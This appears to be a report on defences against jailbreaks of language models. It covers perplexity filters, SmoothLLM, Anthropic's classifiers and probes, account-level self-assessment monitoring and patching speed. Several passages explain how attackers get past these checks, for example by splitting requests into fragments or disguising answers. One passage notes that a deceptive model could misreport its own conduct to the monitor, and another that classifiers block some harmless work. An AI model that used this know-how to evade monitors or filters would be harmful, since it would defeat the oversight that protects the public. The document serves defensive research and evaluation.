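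SmoothLLM relies on the fact that a GCG suffix often stops working when a few of its characters change. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly alters some characters in each, and collects the target's replies. If most of the copies fail to jailbreak the target, the user gets one of the harmless replies. Chao and colleagues used ten copies and altered 10% of the characters.

The majority vote magnifies the difference between fragile and sturdy prompts. If each altered copy of a GCG prompt still works 20% of the time, the chance that at least six of the ten copies work is about 0.6%. If each altered copy of a readable prompt works 90% of the time, the chance is 99.8%.

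The table shows the share of the 100 requests on which each attack succeeded. GCG's figures for the two GPT models come from suffixes found on Vicuna.

| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | none | 88% | 4% | 51% | 48% |
| PAIR | perplexity filter | 81% | 3% | 17% | 40% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 39% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GCG | none | 56% | 2% | 57% | 4% |
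| GCG | perplexity filter | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Both defences nearly eliminated GCG's successes. The perplexity filter barely affected PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4 but removed two thirds of PAIR's successes on GPT-3.5. The filter's result depends only on the prompt, so perhaps the prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 were more unusual than the rest.

A perplexity filter needs little compute, because a small model only has to process the prompt once. However, it can wrongly flag harmless prompts that contain unusual text, such as computer code or a language that the model knows poorly. SmoothLLM needs more compute, because with ten altered copies of each prompt, the target has to write ten replies. The altered characters can also make its answers to harmless questions worse.

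Chao and colleagues conclude that PAIR is much harder to defend against than GCG. That holds for these two defences, but the test was static. They used PAIR to write prompts against an undefended model, then sent those prompts to a defended one. The attacker model got no feedback when SmoothLLM stopped a prompt, so it could not revise that prompt. PAIR's 39% success rate against SmoothLLM on Vicuna is therefore better read as a minimum, because an attacker that searched against the defended model could discard failed prompts and keep looking.

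### Putting the defence inside the loop

An adaptive attack runs the usual loop against the defended system. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

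A low attack success rate on a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence that a defence will hold once attackers know about it. This also applies to models trained on known attacks, such as those of GPT-Red or X-Teaming.

### Filters on the request and the reply

Companies rarely rely only on the model's refusals. They can also put one classifier in front of the model to block harmful requests and another behind it to block harmful replies. An attack then has to get past both classifiers and still produce something useful.

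In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten attacks, including PAIR and TAP, against several filters. They used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. At least one filter could detect nearly every type of attack, so they argue that studies of unprotected models have overstated the practical danger. The table shows the share of PAIR's attempts in which each filter flagged neither the prompt nor the reply (if it checked replies).

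| Filter | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 41% | 18% |
| Llama Guard | 24% | 9% |
| PromptGuard | 1% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 30% | 53% |
| GradSafe | 25% | 8% |

An attempt can pass the filters and still draw a refusal from the model, so these are not success rates. Refusals also explain why OpenAI's service flagged 78% of Mistral's replies but only 2% of Llama-2's. PAIR succeeded on 94% of the requests to Mistral and 25% of those to Llama-2, so far fewer of Llama-2's replies contained harmful content to flag.

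Some of the detections that make PromptGuard look nearly perfect were false alarms. It flagged 55% of Llama-2's replies, more than twice the share of attacks that had succeeded. InjecGuard, which was designed to avoid needless blocking, let through more than half of PAIR's attempts on Mistral. Xin and colleagues conclude that filters still need a better balance between catching attacks and leaving ordinary users alone. They seem to have run the attacks without feedback from the filters, so an attacker that adapted to a filter could probably do better.

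### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic trains its filters on generated examples. The company first writes a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content it allows and forbids. Claude uses this list to generate large numbers of prompts and replies of each kind. The developers translate some of these and rewrite others in the style of known jailbreaks. They then train two classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies, on these examples and a set of harmless queries. When a new type of attack appears, the company can change the list and generate new training data.

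Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, including some designed to evade classifiers. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers in place. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

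Anthropic also tested its defence with people, who could respond to a refusal, unlike the synthetic prompts. They looked for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, 183 people found none that worked against an early prototype, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

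The company then put a version of the system online for a week in February 2025 and invited the public to attack it. The system withstood the attacks for five days. By the end, four participants had got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants who got an answer to at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total.

The attackers' task was easier in the demonstration than it would be in practice. An automatic grader gave participants feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, much as the judge does in PAIR, whereas someone trying to use the answer would have to follow it to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep working on the same weaknesses.

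### Reading the reply together with the request

In the 2025 design, one classifier saw only the request and the other only the reply, so an attacker could spread the harmful meaning across the two. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had split requests into harmless-looking fragments or made the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent by itself.

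Attacks that disguise a request can also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions on a difficult science exam correctly, but its score fell to 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The gap between those two scores worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

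The remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then checks the reply, in the context of the request, as the model writes it. This is more robust but takes 50% more computation. A check that uses less computation therefore runs first and passes only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. A false alarm at this first stage uses a little more computing time but does not cause a refusal.

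In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the protected model has already computed while writing its reply. It estimates the probability of harm as

σ(w · ψ + b),

where ψ is the list of these internal numbers, w and b are values fitted in training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. A probe on one open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

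During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, where the system combined the probe's score (weighted 0.55) with the larger classifier's (weighted 0.45). The system marked 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, less than 1% of what the probe had sent on. It ran in the background for this test and did not block anyone. The combination works well partly because the probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes.

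People spent an estimated 1,736 hours looking for high-risk jailbreaks of the final system. To count as high-risk, a jailbreak had to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Traffic refused | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
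| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The clearest gain is the saving in computation. The final system uses about one fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

The size of the reduction in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's 87% figure comes from comparing the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% published for the 2025 system. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, and against that baseline the reduction is about a third. Some of the refused requests may also have deserved refusal. Mistaken refusals are probably spread unevenly, because in a separate test the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests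 than the external classifiers did. A chemist may therefore get far more refusals than the average suggests.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks. If discoveries were independent, one or none would turn up by chance about 12% of the time. The version without a probe would have produced about 1.7, which is too few to distinguish it from the final system. The questions and the rewards also changed between tests.

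No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Nobody in the bounty had found one for the version without a probe either, but experts outside the bounty did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The UK AI Security Institute later found an automated way past such classifiers, and Anvil outperformed the human testers on Anthropic's production classifiers. The number of hours people spend failing to break a defence is therefore a poor guide to how long it will withstand automated attacks.

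### Treating repeated attempts as evidence

A classifier that blocks a prompt also gives attack loops such as PAIR the feedback they need to revise it. But these loops make many attempts, so a defence that looks at an account's whole history can detect the attack even if it misses some of the individual prompts.

The simplest defence is to limit how many requests an account can make. If each independent attempt has a 3% chance of success, PAIR's 90 prompts have about a 94% chance of producing at least one success. A limit of ten attempts cuts that to 26%. The gain is smaller when some requests are much easier than others, as they were in the Best-of-N tests. A limit as low as ten would also stop many legitimate customers, since a business may send thousands of requests an hour.

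Account-level monitoring can be more selective. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this that Anthropic published in October 2026. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation so far. The assessment records whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. Because it covers the whole conversation, the assessment can detect an attack that no single message reveals.

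On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of those labelled high priority. The false-positive rate was 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so any misuse that it missed does not lower the detection rates.

The method takes little extra computation because it reuses work the model has already done to process the conversation. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese press report, it adds less than 2% to computation, while a separate model that rereads everything can add nearly a quarter.

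Detection also improves as models become more capable. 凤凰网 reports that the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, at the same false-positive rate. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* also argues that misuse detection is itself a capability. The paper comes from researchers outside the large companies, who note that they cannot examine those companies' own monitoring systems.

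Self-assessment is much less effective at blocking attacks immediately. When Anthropic tested it this way, the attack success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. According to 凤凰网, this is because an attacker who sees the block can work out what caused it and try variations. Anthropic therefore runs the assessment where attackers can't see it. Each night, the system groups flags by organisation and passes accounts with repeated serious flags to the safety team.

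Grouping also solves a problem with false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 conversations, self-assessment would flag 78 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. Only about 7% of the flags would be correct, so most of the people blocked on that basis would be innocent.

Attackers are easier to distinguish from ordinary users over many conversations. If an attacker sends 90 prompts and the system flags each with a probability of 78%, it records about 70 flags. An ordinary user with 90 harmless conversations would trigger about one, and the chance of ten or more would be below one in ten million if the errors were independent. They won't be fully independent, because a security researcher may trigger the same flag every day for good reasons. Administrators can exempt approved work, and according to 凤凰网, the system still flags attacks outside the exemption.

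Since June, self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed. In one case, according to 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. As that case shows, account-level detection is best at finding people who misuse a model repeatedly. Someone who needs a single answer may already have it before the nightly review. A prompt transferred from another model also leaves almost no trail.

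The method is also weak because the model being attacked writes the report. If the attack has misled it about what the user wants, its assessment may repeat the error. The news site ifeng (凤凰网) also notes that the method inherits the blind spots of the stronger model that trained it, and that a deceptive model could misreport its own conduct.

The main drawback is the loss of privacy. Claude assesses every conversation without showing the user the result, which 凤凰网 likens to secret surveillance. Some business customers have arrangements under which Anthropic keeps none of their conversations, so it has no records in which to look for patterns. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports on a partial solution, a tool that entered public testing in November. It helps these customers spot misuse spread over many requests while the conversations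 stay in their own cloud storage.

### Closing gaps quickly

If every defence eventually fails, protection also depends on how quickly developers fix the weaknesses. In its 2025 article, Anthropic proposed monitoring for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigating those users, and updating the classifiers when it found a weakness. Anthropic's deployment standard for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Its report on that standard assesses the rapid response to jailbreaks separately.

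A simple model shows how speed and robustness work together. Suppose attackers need D hours on average to find a new jailbreak after each repair, and the developer needs R hours to notice it and close it. A working jailbreak then exists for a share

R / (D + R)

of the time. If D is 30 hours, roughly what the one high-risk jailbreak against Anthropic's final system took, and R is 24, the share is 44%. If a better defence raises D to 300 hours, it falls to about 7%. Cutting R to 2.4 hours would have the same effect.

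This is too favourable to the developer in one respect, because R includes the time before anyone notices the jailbreak. An attacker who uses a jailbreak sparingly may keep it for months. Monitoring and the bounties Anthropic pays for reports shorten that period. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says it used each case to strengthen its safeguards.

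*An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical developer that attacks its own safeguards to estimate how much effort it takes to evade them. The developer then uses that estimate to model how much its AI system would add to the danger. Under this approach, a defence can be breakable as long as evading it takes enough effort to keep the risk low. The developer must update the estimate as automated attackers reduce the effort required.

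Quick patches can also make a model refuse more, because the easiest way to stop an attack is to block everything that resembles it. Anthropic calls the extra area blocked around forbidden content a "safety margin". It widened this margin for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers compared with earlier models, and accepts that they block some harmless work. Until Anthropic has better ways to confirm who is asking, the classifiers also block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission.

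### Which failures to fix first

A developer that automatically attacks its own models may find more jailbreaks than it can fix at once. Attack success rate is little help in deciding which to fix first, because it gives a jailbreak that yields widely published information the same weight as one that helps an expert break into a power station.

When it made Fable 5 available again after a withdrawal, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Assessors score each jailbreak on four questions:

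- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker discover or obtain it?

The sum of the scores sets a minimum severity level. Assessors can raise the level, for example if the weakness will take a long time to fix, but they cannot lower it. Each level is several times more serious than the one below it. If each step multiplied the seriousness by five, one critical jailbreak would deserve as much attention as 125 low-severity ones.

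A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores CJS-0, whatever its other features. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been severe. Today, every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score CJS-0.

Automated attackers affect discoverability, the last of the four scores. This score ranges from zero for a technique that takes months of specialist work to find to full marks for one that is very easy to find, even if nobody has published it. If an automated attacker such as PAIR can find a jailbreak in an afternoon, secrecy offers little protection, and the developer should fix the vulnerability sooner.

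The scale is a draft and covers only cybersecurity. Its scores also depend on judgement, and a company rating jailbreaks of its own product has a reason to rate them low. Assessors can raise a level but not lower it, but they can still keep it low by choosing low values for the four scores that set the minimum.
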